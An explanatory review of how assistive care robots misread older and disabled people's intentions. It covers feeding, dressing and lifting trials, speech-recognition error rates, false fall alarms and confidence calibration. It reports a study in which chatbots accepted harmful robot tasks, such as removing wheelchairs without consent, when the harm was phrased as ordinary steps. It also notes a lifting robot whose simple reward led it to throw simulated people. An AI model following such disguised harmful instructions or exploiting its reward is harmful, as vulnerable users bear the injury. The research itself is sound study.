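The drop from 0.903 to 0.719 resembles the gap between recorded and live results for artificial legs. Part of the drop may come from changes the researchers made to the robot between the studies. The 14 people were healthy, aged 21 to 27, and imitating spasms under an occupational therapist's guidance, so real spasms could be harder to recognise.

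The same 14 people also compared four versions of the arm. They were least satisfied with the one that treated every contact as a bite, because it pulled away as soon as they touched the fork with their tongues. A version that recognised bites but ignored spasms pressed significantly harder during a spasm than the versions that gave way. People gave the highest ratings to the version that distinguished all four types of contact. However, the researchers supplied every version with the true type of contact, so the comparison shows the benefit of perfect recognition but not how comfortable people would be with a recogniser that scores 0.719.

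A feeding robot can also go wrong before the fork reaches the mouth. In another test, 15 unimpaired people imitated a sudden forward spasm as the arm approached. An arm that had located the mouth only once, at the start, kept moving towards them, while the new system, which tracked the mouth continuously, backed away.

The complete system then fed 13 people aged 25 to 49 who need help with eating. Several had spasms, and one could bite only with the left molars. The participants rated the system safe and comfortable. This is good evidence that the method can work for people with severe physical impairments, but the sessions were short, researchers were present, and all 13 participants could tell them if something felt wrong.

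### Meals outside the laboratory

In real homes and offices, ordinary technical faults cause misreadings. *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System* (Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues) describes University of Washington work with a robot arm that users control through a web app. Six people with motor impairments, aged 42 to 62, each ate one meal with it in an office, conference room or cafeteria. One of them, a 43-year-old man with a high spinal cord injury who had helped design the system, later used it at home for ten meals over five days.

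Across the first six meals, users resolved 47 problems themselves and researchers stepped in 24 times, for example to move a plate or restart software. Most of these problems had nothing to do with the user's intention, but one did. If the user turned on a setting called auto-continue, the arm advanced whenever its camera detected a face at the expected distance. When a user sent the arm away from his mouth with this setting on, the camera detected his face again and the arm came straight back, because the software treated the presence of a face as a wish for food. The researchers fixed the fault after the first participant's meal.

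Lighting caused more trouble at home, where reflections on the man's forehead produced false face detections. In some conditions he no longer wanted the arm to approach by itself, because he didn't want it "nearing my eyes". On campus, the arm had brought the food to a usable position every time for five of the six users and 94% of the time for the sixth. At home, it delivered at least 80% of bites by itself in only six of the ten meals.

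He found several ways to regain control. A carer put a cap on his head to stop the reflections. He could pause the arm at any point and steer it himself. He also worked out a resting position from which a single rotation brought the fork to his mouth, so one button press replaced a long series of commands. The arm stopped if it met more than one newton of force near the face, roughly the weight of 100 grams, and he had an emergency stop within reach.

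These remedies require the person to pay attention and to be able to give the robot commands. The man couldn't work while he ate, because he had to watch the robot. A participant who used voice control couldn't send the arm away while he was chewing or while others were talking. Someone with dementia might not understand why the fork keeps returning or remember which button stops it.

*FEAST* (Jenamani, Silver and colleagues, 2025) gave users even more ways to change the robot's behaviour. The researchers tested an arm that offers food and drink and wipes the mouth, over six meals in the homes of two people. These appear to be the same two people who later tried WAFFLE, so the home evidence for both systems comes from very few users. The researchers intervened 18 times, but 15 of those were for problems with hardware or the web page, such as a damaged marker on the mug or a network fault.

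The robot treated a nod as a signal that the user had finished drinking. When the person with multiple sclerosis leaned forward for a sip, their head tipped down, and the robot took the drink away too soon. This user switched to pressing a button. The other user expected that talking during a social meal would set off the open-mouth signal, so they created a new signal that required holding the mouth open.

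Changing the settings also led to errors. Users could type or speak a request, and a language model converted it into new settings. The person with multiple sclerosis asked to use the button only after a sip, but the model also applied the change to the fork and the mouth wiper. It took several rounds of questions and requests to correct this. On another occasion, the wiper was so close to the other user's face that he couldn't look at the screen to see which gesture the robot was waiting for.

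Some of FEAST's safeguards work even when recognition fails. Its fork holder breaks under excessive force, leaving only the tip in the user's mouth. The robot also rejects any face it detects outside the expected area, such as the face of a carer standing behind the user. These safeguards limit the harm an error can cause, but the robot may still offer food the user doesn't want.

### Snags and unnoticed pain in dressing

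Dressing is harder to make safe with a force limit, because a sleeve always pulls on the arm. A limit of one newton would stop the robot constantly. A higher limit lets normal dressing continue, but also lets a problem build up before the robot reacts.

When a robot pulls a cardigan sleeve up an older woman's arm, it may meet resistance because the cuff has caught on her thumb, her elbow is stiff, or she is drawing her arm back because her shoulder hurts. The force sensor gives much the same reading in each case. If the robot treats the resistance as ordinary friction and keeps pulling, it can strain a joint or tear fragile skin.

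*Hybrid Control Strategies for Safe and Adaptive Robot-Assisted Dressing* (Rafiq, James and colleagues, 2025) sets two force thresholds. Above 15 newtons, the robot records a potential snag. Above 35 newtons, about the weight of 3.5 kilograms, it pauses and lets its arm give way. The researchers derived these thresholds from sessions in which an occupational therapist pulled a sleeve onto seven healthy people who held their arms as some stroke patients do. They expect to need different thresholds for older people and stroke patients.

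After a pause, a chatbot asks the wearer to free the garment or stop the task. In another version, the robot tries to free it by drawing back and changing its path. Two healthy members of the research group tested both versions with deliberate snags in the sleeve. With the wearer's help, the system resolved 25 of 31 severe snags, and the wearer ended the task in the other six. Working alone, the robot resolved 20 of 23 and gave up on the other three after up to 40 seconds. Recovery took about seven seconds on average in both versions.

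In three comparison trials without these controls, the force reached 40 to 60 newtons and the wearer had to press the emergency stop. The controls prevent much of that build-up, but they don't react early. In one recorded snag, the robot kept dressing for more than seven seconds after the 15-newton warning, until the force reached the 35-newton limit. It then paused within about five milliseconds.

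Many people who need help with dressing can't reach across and unhook a caught cuff, as a healthy colleague could. For them, it matters more how often the robot recovers on its own and whether a carer is close enough to help.

Pain is a separate problem from force. The robot can detect that something hurts only if the wearer types a message. It then pauses and asks whether to continue more gently or stop. If she asks for gentler handling, it slows down, and if she still wants it slower when it is already at its minimum speed, it abandons the task. Rafiq and colleagues ran three trials with simulated pain. Two ended at the elbow, and in the third the robot finished dressing the arm after slowing down twice.

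In the trial that Rafiq and colleagues describe most fully, the force peaked at only about five newtons before the wearer reported pain, so a force limit of 15 or 35 newtons would not have prevented it. Slowing down may not help either, because a stiff shoulder can hurt at any speed once the arm is in the wrong position. A woman with dementia might grimace or pull away without typing anything, and this robot cannot recognise a grimace. The team plans to add speech and to check the robot's behaviour against safety rules while it runs.

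### Lifting someone who moves

Miller, Almheiri and colleagues (2026) report in *Into My Arms* what they believe is the first time a humanoid robot has moved a medical mannequin from bed to wheelchair without human help during the lift. The robot, AIREC, which was designed for care work, slid its arms under the mannequin, carried it to the chair and set it down.

The mannequin was 155 centimetres tall but weighed only 15 kilograms, about as much as a three-year-old. AIREC can carry at most about 35 kilograms, less than nearly all adults weigh. Some earlier lifting robots could handle up to 80 kilograms. *CART-MPC* (2025), a paper on robots that help with transfers, reports that safety concerns and the machines' size have limited this approach, and that carers do not actively use them.

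AIREC learned the lift in simulation by reinforcement learning, in which software tries many movements and receives a numerical reward for good ones. With a simpler reward design, mainly for getting the simulated person to the chair, the robot sometimes threw the person or carried them upside down by the ankles. Rewards for staying close to the body and following a rough path made the carry much more consistent.

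For the physical demonstration, the researchers replayed movements from the simulation open-loop, so the robot did not adjust them in response to its sensors. If the mannequin had slipped, the arms would have continued along the same path. The demonstration shows that AIREC can perform the movements, but it did not test intention recognition, because the mannequin had no intentions and the robot was not responding to it.

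A person may move while a robot is lifting her, which changes the task. She may grab the bed rail because she feels unsafe, so the lift pulls on her shoulder. She may stiffen, so that her hips slide off the robot's forearm, or lean towards the chair to help, shifting her weight away from where the robot predicted it would be. Miller and colleagues studied this problem only in simulation. They applied random forces of 300 to 500 newtons to the simulated person's chest to represent sudden movements such as spasms, and the robot learned to hold the body more tightly.

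A tighter hold makes sense for a spasm, but a person who pushes against the robot because she is frightened or in pain may produce a similar force. She needs the robot to loosen its grip or put her down. If it mistakes her protest for a spasm, it will restrain her, and it may hold her more firmly the harder she struggles. The random forces in the simulation carried no information about what the person wanted, so the robot could not have learned to distinguish protests from spasms.

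Stopping halfway is more dangerous for a lifting robot than for a feeding arm, because it leaves a person in the air rather than food. AIREC has a stability monitor that can halt it mid-task. Halting may keep the robot from toppling, but a woman being lifted is then left resting on two narrow supports under her back and thighs, and she can slide or struggle for breath while a carer works out how to free her. Before her hips leave the mattress, the robot can safely lower its arms and wait. Once she is in the air, it has to bring her to the bed or the chair, whichever it can reach without dropping her, even if the lift was a mistake.

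## What goes wrong when a robot misunderstands what an older person says or needs?

A robot can also do harm without touching anyone. If a woman calls out from the bathroom floor and the speech recogniser gets her words wrong, nobody may come. If she forgets that she has taken a pill and the robot reminds her to take it, she may take another. Force sensors don't register these errors, and the person may never learn of them. Evidence on such errors comes mostly from transcription tests, small experiments on trust, and interviews.

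### How often speech recognition fails older people

Most tests report the word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + extra words) ÷ words actually spoken

A transcript's word error rate is only a rough guide to how often a robot would do the wrong thing. Suppose a woman says, "Don't give me that red pill." A transcript that drops "don't" has one error in six words, a rate of 17%, and reverses her meaning. Replacing "that" with "the" gives the same error rate but does no harm.

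Cohn, Lanzi and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment*, measured how much dementia adds to speech recognition errors. Two versions of the recogniser Whisper, both small enough for a laptop, transcribed recordings of 83 older Americans reading commands to Amazon's voice assistant, such as "Alexa, turn off the bedroom light". The word error rate was about 12% for the 30 people with normal cognition, 14% for the 28 with mild impairment and 32% for the 25 with dementia. Quieter and less steady voices produced more errors. People with dementia fared worst with commands that control devices, but about as well as the others with reminders.

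If errors fell on each word independently, a robot would correctly recognize all three words of a call such as "help me up" about 68% of the time at a 12% word error rate and 31% of the time at 32%. Real errors tend to cluster, so both figures are probably too low, but the difference between them would matter to someone who has fallen.

Everyday speech is probably harder to recognise than these recordings, because the participants read from a script and Cohn and colleagues excluded four people with severe impairment. Two participants with dementia had so much trouble saying the wake word, "Alexa", that the assistant registered very few of their commands. But the larger version of Whisper made fewer errors and improved most for people with dementia, so a robot with a stronger recogniser may do better than 32%.

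For older people in general, accuracy depends a lot on which speech recogniser the robot uses. *GigaSpeechBench* (Tu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) includes about ten hours each of English and Chinese speech by older adults, taken from YouTube and most of it spontaneous. Word error rates for English ranged from 13.5% to 36.9% across 14 recognisers. For Chinese, where researchers count characters instead of words, error rates ranged from 9.1% to 49.2% across 16 recognisers. The benchmark has no matching set of younger speakers, so it can't separate the effect of age from that of noisy recordings. Tu and colleagues also removed speech too unclear to transcribe, which probably excluded some of the people whose speech is hardest for a robot to recognise.

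Speech recognisers seem to make the most errors with the oldest speakers. In *WildElder* (2025), a test on Chinese speech, errors stayed fairly stable between ages 70 and 85, rose markedly after that, and were highest between 90 and 95. The character error rate was about 16.9% for men and 10.4% for women. An average can also hide individual failures. *Out of the Box, into the Clinic?* (Van Dijk, Kuiper and colleagues, 2025) tested recognisers on older Dutch adults talking to a health chatbot and found high word error rates on some inputs.

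Speech recognition error rates vary most for people with dysarthria, which is slurred or weak speech caused by a neurological condition such as stroke or Parkinson's disease. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (Alsayegh and Masood, 2025) tested eight commercial services on 732 recordings from eight people with cerebral palsy or motor neurone disease (ALS). The leading services got 1–2% of words wrong for mild dysarthria, but every service got more than 51% wrong for severe dysarthria. A robot with that error rate would be of little use in an emergency, though the exact figure could easily change with other speakers because only four of the eight had severe dysarthria.

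Training speech recognition systems on impaired speech can greatly reduce their errors. *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (Moure, Pokel and colleagues, 2026) compared 25 systems on 11,218 recordings from 437 people with Parkinson's disease, ALS, cerebral palsy or Down syndrome. Without extra training, the best system had a word error rate of 13.4%. Extra training cut another system's rate from 13.9% to 6.7%, measured on people whose voices were not in the training data. Across ten models, telling the system the speaker's diagnosis made little difference or added errors.

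Contest results support this. In *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (Zheng, Phukon and colleagues, 2025), which used speech from more than 500 people with speech disabilities, the winning system had a word error rate of 8.11%. In the follow-up contest, the recogniser described in *Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech* (Nguyen, Dinh and Phan, 2026) had a character error rate of 7.81%, about half that of the organisers' baseline. Its error rate was 2.58% on sentences that had appeared in its training and 6.42% on new ones. Previous exposure to the speaker's voice made less difference. This suggests that training a recogniser on a few fixed emergency phrases could help, although a frightened person may not use them. Published averages may also understate a system's errors on new sentences if the test repeats sentences from training.

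### Right words, wrong moment

A robot can transcribe an older person's words perfectly and still do the wrong thing. "I'm all right" can mean that the person is fine, is embarrassed, or didn't catch the question. The New Hampshire robot described earlier asks for a yes or no, which makes the words easier to recognise but doesn't allow for an answer such as "not until my programme finishes".

A robot that gives medication reminders may have to infer from a camera or a pill box, rather than from anything the person says, whether she has taken her dose. A mistake could lead her to take a second dose after an unnecessary reminder, or to miss a dose because the robot didn't remind her. Reminders can also be wrong when the robot has recognized everything correctly. Menon and Holthaus, in *Does A Loss Of Social Credibility Impact Robot Safety?*, point out that users can program some assistive robots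 themselves, and that an inexperienced user may set reminders for the wrong time or frequency.

### Why most fall alarms can be false

A fall alarm for someone who has only sat down heavily is a false assist. Even a good detector can produce many of these, because people sit down far more often than they fall.

Take a detector that catches 95% of falls and wrongly flags 1% of sitting movements. A woman who sits down 200 times a day, counting every shift on the edge of a bed, sets off two false alarms a day, or 730 a year. If she falls once a year, the detector raises 0.95 true alarms a year on average. The share of alarms that are real is

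0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 730) ≈ 0.13%

or about one in 770. Engineers can make the detector stricter, but then it misses more falls. The first row below is the detector just described, and the other two use invented settings.

| Falls caught | Sitting movements wrongly flagged | False alarms a year | Share of alarms that are real | One missed fall every |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | 730 | 0.13% | 20 years |
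| 85% | 0.1% | 73 | 1.2% | 7 years |
| 60% | 0.01% | 7 | 7.6% | 2.5 years |

Even the strictest setting is wrong more than nine times out of ten, and by then it misses two falls in five.

The detector's own confidence may not reflect this. Suppose engineers trained it on equal numbers of falls and sitting movements. In those recordings, 99% of its alarms are correct (0.95 ÷ 0.96), so it could attach 99% confidence to an alarm that, in her home, is right one time in 770. Its prior, the starting probability in Bayes' rule, is wrong because half the training examples were falls, but only about one in 73,000 of her movements is.

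In a nursing home with 40 such residents, staff would get 80 false alarms a day and a real one roughly every ten days. At three minutes each, the false alarms would take four hours of staff time a day. The robot could first ask the resident whether she is all right, which would keep most false alarms from reaching staff. But she would have to answer twice a day, and she might be unable to answer after a real fall.

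People who hear repeated false alarms tend to respond more slowly or stop responding, an effect known as alarm fatigue. As a result, no one may come to help even when the detector correctly reports a fall.

### Does an irritating robot stop being a safe one?

Menon and Holthaus extend this worry from alarms to everything else the robot does. Many assistive robots warn the user about a danger but don't remove it. If the robot tells her that the oven is on, the fire risk falls only if she turns it off. Whether she does depends partly on what they call social credibility, which is how well the robot follows the social norms of its surroundings, such as not interrupting a conversation and not standing too close. Each badly timed prompt lowers that credibility. Once it falls below what they call the disengagement threshold, she ignores the robot or switches it off, and its warnings no longer protect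 her even though the sensors and software work perfectly.

If that is right, a misreading that looks harmless, such as offering her a drink while she is on the phone, makes a later warning about the oven less likely to work. Menon's practical guidance for developers, *Considering human/machine interactions*, recommends that a robot nearing the threshold drop, delay or soften any prompt that isn't critical to safety. But it is difficult to decide which prompts are critical. Menon gives offering a drink as an example of a routine prompt, but in a heatwave it may matter more than any other prompt that day.

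The supporting evidence in the original paper comes from other fields. Drivers said they wanted to be able to turn off a speed-warning system they found irritating, though they agreed it would help them. Pilots tried to debug their cockpit automation when it did something unexpected. Neither group is much like older people at home, and the drivers were only stating a preference.

Holthaus, Menon and Amirabdollahian then tested this directly in *How a Robot's Social Credibility Affects Safety Performance?* They had 30 people solve Sudoku puzzles in a furnished house while a robot interrupted with four warnings: one about the oven, two about power plugs and one about another robot overheating. The robot was polite to half of the people, but with the other half it passed too close, interrupted from behind and opened with "Hey!" People tended to act more often on the polite robot's warnings,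 especially the second plug warning. They also responded noticeably less to the second plug warning than to the first, as alarm fatigue would predict, although a single repetition is a weak test of it.

With 15 people in each group, the researchers did not expect statistically significant differences and reported only trends. Menon's guidance describes the link as "demonstrated", but the experiment doesn't support a claim that strong. The experiment also varied the robot's manners but not its accuracy, since the oven and the plugs really were on, so it can't show what happens when a polite robot keeps being wrong.

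In *Friendly but Faulty*, Giorgi, Tirotto and colleagues (2022) tested 17 people, most over 60, with a small humanoid robot that told them which of two food supplements to take. The robot was either warm, with a handshake and sympathetic remarks, or cold. For ten people, it named the night-time pill during the day and then corrected itself. Those ten rated their trust in the robot at 3.12 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.67 among people who saw no mistake.

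| | No mistake | Mistake, then correction |
|---|---|---|
| Warm robot | 4.11 (3 people) | 3.12 (4 people) |
| Cold robot | 3.33 (4 people) | 3.11 (6 people) |

A warm manner was associated with higher trust only when the robot got the pill right. Each group had just three to six people, so this could be chance. If the finding holds up, there is a limit to how much good manners can help keep people heeding a robot's warnings after it makes mistakes. People who trusted the robot more were also more willing to have one at home.

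Giorgi and colleagues measured trust with a questionnaire after one short session, which doesn't show whether people would act on a warning. They had also told the participants in advance which pill was which, so that they would notice the mistake. Someone who relies on the robot because she can't remember would have no way to notice, and for her the greater danger may be trusting it too much. A convincing test of the credibility argument would put a detector in older people's homes, let it raise false alarms for some months, and count how many true alarms people still act on.

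### When the harmful instruction sounds like tidying

Some newer robots use a language model to turn spoken requests into actions. The feeding robot FEAST, for example, uses one to change its settings when asked. The request itself may be harmful because the speaker misspoke, doesn't realise what would happen if the robot carried it out, or means harm.

In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024) asked four chatbots from December 2023 whether various tasks were acceptable for an imagined robot to carry out. Of the 31 harmful tasks, the only one that all four accepted was removing people's mobility aids, such as wheelchairs, without their permission. In total, Microsoft's Copilot accepted one harmful task, Google's Gemini three, ChatGPT eight and HuggingChat ten. The chatbots were better at rejecting harmful tasks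 when the harm was named than when the task was described as a series of ordinary steps. For example, moving some walking frames into a corner sounds like housework unless the model accounts for who needs them.

The researchers ran this test once, in text, without a robot. ChatGPT was running GPT-3.5 and HuggingChat was running Llama 2, so the result doesn't show how a 2026 model would answer. But even a better model can't solve the problem from the words alone. Moving a walking frame out of the way helps if its owner has agreed, but leaves her stranded if she hasn't. The command is the same in both cases, so the robot has to find out from her whether she has agreed.

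### Refusals, privacy and dignity

Taking away a walking frame restricts someone's freedom even if she never tries to stand up. Smaller harms of this kind can occur every day, and they don't appear in injury statistics.

Zhong and Schmiedel, in *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, interviewed people in a nursing home and held group discussions about a planned robot that would remind residents of therapy sessions and walk with them to the therapy room. The 23 participants were five residents, eight carers, five therapists, three relatives and two bystanders. Every group agreed that a resident may refuse to go, but all except the residents wanted the robot to try to persuade her first.

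That leaves the robot to judge how firm a refusal is. One therapist said that staff always try at least twice, and that it takes a human sense of the person to know whether two more sentences are worthwhile. The therapist doubted that a robot could pick up such nuances. A robot that mistakes an older woman's firm refusal for hesitation badgers her, perhaps until she gives in, and then records her as willing. The opposite mistake makes her miss a session she might have been glad to attend.

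Some refusals are even harder to interpret. One resident would go back to the room alone after therapy so as not to "burden" the robot too much. The resident may prefer to go alone, or may want the company but be too polite to accept it. Carers worried that some residents can't judge the danger of walking back alone, and one carer said that safety should then come first. Zhong and Schmiedel suggest looking for designs that keep a resident safe without taking away her sense of independence, but this won't always be possible for residents who can't judge the danger. All five residents in the study could explain what they wanted, so it gives little direct evidence about people who can't.

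Residents also disagreed about what counts as respectful. One was satisfied if the robot knocked, came in and explained why it was there. Another said it must not enter without permission. One wanted it to work out whether a person was in the mood to talk. A carer objected to any mention of health or family in the hallway, where others could overhear. A robot that behaved the same way with everyone would offend some of them even if it recognised every word correctly.

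Better recognition can intrude on a person's privacy because it usually needs more data about them. A camera in the bathroom could help to distinguish a fall from sitting down heavily. Zhong and Schmiedel describe earlier research in which Kim and colleagues asked professionals about an older person who wants such a camera to stop filming. Medical staff were concerned for the person's dignity and thought the request should be respected immediately, while carers saw the monitoring as part of their duty. Kim and colleagues responded with software that analyses joint movements without storing the camera's images. This makes it less likely that anyone will see the footage, but it doesn't settle whether the robot may keep monitoring a person who has asked it to stop.

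## What is calibrated uncertainty, and how is it measured and repaired?

The fall detector in the earlier example attached 99% confidence to alarms that were right one time in 770. The fault lies in the detector's calibration, which is the match between confidence and how often the answer is right. Out of every 100 answers that a calibrated recogniser gives with 80% confidence, about 80 are correct. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write the condition like this:

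P(answer is correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1

Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is different from calibration. A recogniser that is right 95% of the time is badly calibrated if its confidence is always 60%. One that is right only 40% of the time can be perfectly calibrated, and a robot can still use it fairly safely by not moving whenever confidence is low.

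To check calibration, engineers need many answers and a record of what the person really wanted each time. A single answer isn't enough. If the recogniser gives 80% to tea and the woman wanted her pills, the 80% may still have been correct, because one in five answers given at 80% should be wrong.

Overconfidence tends to cause false assists, because weak guesses pass the robot's threshold for acting. Underconfidence causes missed assists. The lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) treat overconfidence as the worse fault because it creates a false sense of security.

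### Measuring the gap

To measure calibration, engineers sort answers into groups with similar confidence, called bins, and compare each bin's confidence with its accuracy. Here is an invented set of 100 answers:

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 36 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | 40 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, with each bin weighted by its share of the answers:

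ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy − confidence|

ECE = 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.22

So confidence is off by 22 percentage points on average. The largest gap, 30 points, is the maximum calibration error. It matters more than the average for a robot that acts only at high confidence, because that robot acts on the 60 answers at 0.9, where the gap is 30 points.

A reliability diagram plots the same information, with confidence along the bottom and accuracy up the side. A perfectly calibrated recogniser's points lie on the diagonal. Both points in this example lie below it, so the recogniser is overconfident.

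Research from 2005 had found that neural networks were usually well calibrated, but Guo and colleagues later made the problem of overconfidence widely known. When they tested a 110-layer network on a standard set of small photographs, its ECE was 16.5%, compared with 4.9% for an old five-layer design that made more mistakes. Their explanation is that a large network can learn to classify nearly all its training examples correctly, after which it can improve its training score only by becoming more confident. But size isn't the only factor. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, cites later work in which some of the newest designs were among the best calibrated, so engineers have to measure the calibration of each recogniser.

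A single ECE value is less reliable than it looks because it depends on how answers are grouped into bins. Suppose a recogniser gives 50 answers with 0.6 confidence, of which 40 are right, and 50 with 0.8 confidence, of which 30 are right. The ECE is 0.20 if each confidence level has its own bin, but zero if all the answers share one bin, because average confidence and accuracy are then both 0.70. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) describes binned estimates as biased and highly sensitive to choices such as the number of bins.

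Small tests also exaggerate calibration error. A perfectly calibrated recogniser that gives ten answers at 80% confidence will get exactly eight right only about 30% of the time, and any other result looks like miscalibration. Lane notes that measured ECE falls as the test set grows, even if calibration stays the same. This makes it hard to judge a robot's calibration for one woman from a few days of use.

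### Why a low ECE can hide a useless recogniser

A recogniser can get an ECE of zero without observing the person. If a woman wants her tea 56% of the time, software that always answers "tea" with 56% confidence is perfectly calibrated. But its confidence never changes, so the robot can't use it to tell a good moment to help from a bad one.

The Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting, exposes this. It is the average squared distance between the confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0:

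Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. An answer given with 0.9 confidence adds 0.01 to the score if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. The three invented recognisers below all have the same accuracy.

| Recogniser | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident: 60 answers at 0.9 (36 right), 40 at 0.6 (20 right) | 56% | 0.22 | 0.302 |
| Constant: 100 answers at 0.56 (56 right) | 56% | 0 | 0.246 |
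| Informative: 60 answers at 0.8 (48 right), 40 at 0.2 (8 right) | 56% | 0 | 0.160 |

Unlike ECE, the Brier score can distinguish the informative recogniser from the constant one. With the informative recogniser, the robot could act on the 60 answers given with 0.8 confidence and be right four times in five.

Lane explains how to split such a score into parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

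Reliability is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy. Resolution measures how far each bin's accuracy is from overall accuracy, so higher is better. Uncertainty depends here only on overall accuracy and equals 0.56 × 0.44, or 0.246. For the overconfident recogniser, the score is 0.058 − 0.002 + 0.246 = 0.302. Perfect recalibration would remove the 0.058, but resolution would still be only 0.002. The repaired recogniser would report 60% and 50% confidence instead of 90% and 60%, and its score of 0.244 would barely beat the constant guess.

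Log loss, the other common score, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the recogniser gave to the true intention. If the recogniser gave it 0.9, the loss is 0.11. At 0.1 the loss is 2.30, at 0.01 it is 4.61, and at zero it is infinite. The heavy penalty for confident mistakes suits a care robot, since those are the ones that lead to false assists. But Lane warns that one wrongly labelled example can dominate the result. That is a risk with intentions, because the person labelling a video often has to guess what someone wanted.

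Both scores are "proper", meaning that a recogniser scores best in the long run by giving the true probabilities. If a woman wants tea 70% of the time in a certain situation, a confidence of 0.7 gives an average Brier score of 0.21, while a confidence of 0.9 gives a worse score of 0.25.

ECE usually measures calibration only for the top answer, which can be inadequate when an unlikely intention is the dangerous one to miss. If a robot assigns 80% to "reach for the cup" and 2% to "steady herself because she feels dizzy", it needs both probabilities to be about right to decide what to do.

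### Ambiguity in the situation and ignorance in the model

A recogniser may give the cup and the pill box 50% each because the woman's hand is halfway between them and her movement so far would be the same for either. Engineers call this aleatoric or data uncertainty. It comes from ambiguity in the situation, so more recordings of the same movement won't help. The recogniser may also give 50% each because she moves in a way that its training examples didn't include. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from gaps in the model's training, and training on people who move as she does should reduce it.

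The distinction matters because the robot can resolve ambiguity by waiting or asking, but engineers have to fix ignorance. A single confidence figure mixes the two and may not reflect ignorance at all. Valdenegro-Toro shows that a network trained on handwritten digits can assign high confidence to its answers for some pictures of clothing.

The line between the two kinds is also less clear than textbook definitions suggest. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, point out that a system able to ask the user a question can remove ambiguity that would otherwise be permanent. They are writing about chatbots, but a robot can do the same by asking "Tea or pills?" *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) argues that uncertainty is reducible only relative to a stated resource, such as more data or an extra sensor. By that standard, two overlapping reaches that are ambiguous to a robot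 with one camera may be quite clear if it has a second.

Collecting more data does not always reduce ignorance either. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves this with a simple case in which all the training data come from one condition and the question concerns another. Engineers learn nothing about the second condition by collecting more data from the first, but a single observation from the second could answer the question. If a robot has recorded a woman only on her good days, it may learn very little from another month of good days about what she means when she reaches out on a bad one.

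Some methods try to report ambiguity and ignorance as two separate numbers. Kirchhof and colleagues cite a comparison in which the two estimates rose and fell almost together, with rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. A robot that used those numbers to decide whether to ask its user or alert its engineers would often choose more or less at random.

### Combining speech, gesture and gaze

Another source of evidence can reduce ambiguity. In a 2019 kitchen experiment, Trick and colleagues multiplied the probabilities from four classifiers to identify nine intentions, such as getting a tomato or receiving help to stand up. On 90 test examples, the speech classifier alone was 63% accurate, gesture 86%, gaze 59% and the objects on the table 79%. Combining all four raised accuracy to 94%. Accuracy was slightly higher without speech, so an extra source doesn't always help.

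Trick and colleagues measured uncertainty mainly by entropy, which is zero when one intention has all the probability and highest when every intention has an equal share:

entropy = −Σ pᵢ × ln pᵢ

In the earlier example, the two agreeing classifiers raise the probability of the cup from 60% to 78%, and entropy falls from 0.90 to 0.59. Low entropy means the recogniser is confident, whether or not that confidence is justified.

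Combining sources can make calibration worse when their errors aren't independent. If the gaze classifier always agrees with the gesture classifier, the answer is still right 60% of the time, but multiplying their probabilities raises the confidence to 78%. The combined recogniser is then overconfident, even though each classifier is calibrated on its own.

Encouragingly, the combined recogniser was most uncertain about requests for a bread roll, where it also made most of its mistakes. It tended to confuse the roll with the tomato. But all 90 examples came from one person, and the researchers did not measure calibration. They left making the robot's behaviour depend on its uncertainty to future work. Saborío, Vinci and colleagues (2025) have since tested a physical robot that plans its actions around uncertain estimates of intention (*Uncertainty-Resilient Active Intention Recognition for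 Robotic Assistants*).

### Repairing the confidence

Engineers can often repair overconfidence without retraining the recogniser. They set aside some labelled examples, compare confidence with accuracy on them, and fit a correction.

Temperature scaling divides every raw score by the same number T, the temperature, before softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ ÷ T) ÷ Σ exp(zⱼ ÷ T)

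With raw scores of 4, 2 and 1 for drink, pill box and push away, the probabilities are:

| Temperature | Drink | Pill box | Push away |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1 (no change) | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| T = 2 | 0.63 | 0.23 | 0.14 |

"Drink" is still the answer, so accuracy stays the same, but the confidence in it dropped from 84% to 63%. Engineers choose the T that gives the lowest log loss on the held-out examples, which takes a fraction of a second. In experiments by Guo and colleagues, tuning this one number cut the ECE of the 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3%.

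Platt scaling fits two numbers, a and b, in an S-shaped curve:

new confidence = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(a × raw score + b)))

For instance, with a = 0.5 and b = −1.5, a raw score of 4 becomes a confidence of 0.62 and a raw score of 2 becomes 0.38.

Isotonic regression fits a staircase that can rise or stay level as the original confidence increases, but never fall. The recogniser that was right 80% of the time at 0.6 confidence and 60% of the time at 0.8 would need a downward step, so isotonic regression merges the two groups into one step at 0.70. Because the method doesn't assume a particular curve, it helps when the error has an odd shape, but it needs more held-out data to place the steps reliably. Each flat step also gives the same confidence to answers that used to differ, so the robot can no longer rank them.

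Guo and colleagues assume that the held-out examples come from the same distribution as the cases the recogniser will later be used on. A correction fitted on healthy volunteers may therefore not work for a woman with a tremor.

Even a good correction is limited, because it changes the confidence scores but hardly changes how answers rank by confidence. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) shows that a correction that preserves this ranking does not change the trade-off between accuracy and coverage, the share of occasions on which the system acts. If a robot is right 80% of the time when it acts only on its most confident quarter of cases, it will still be right 80% of the time on that quarter after such a correction.

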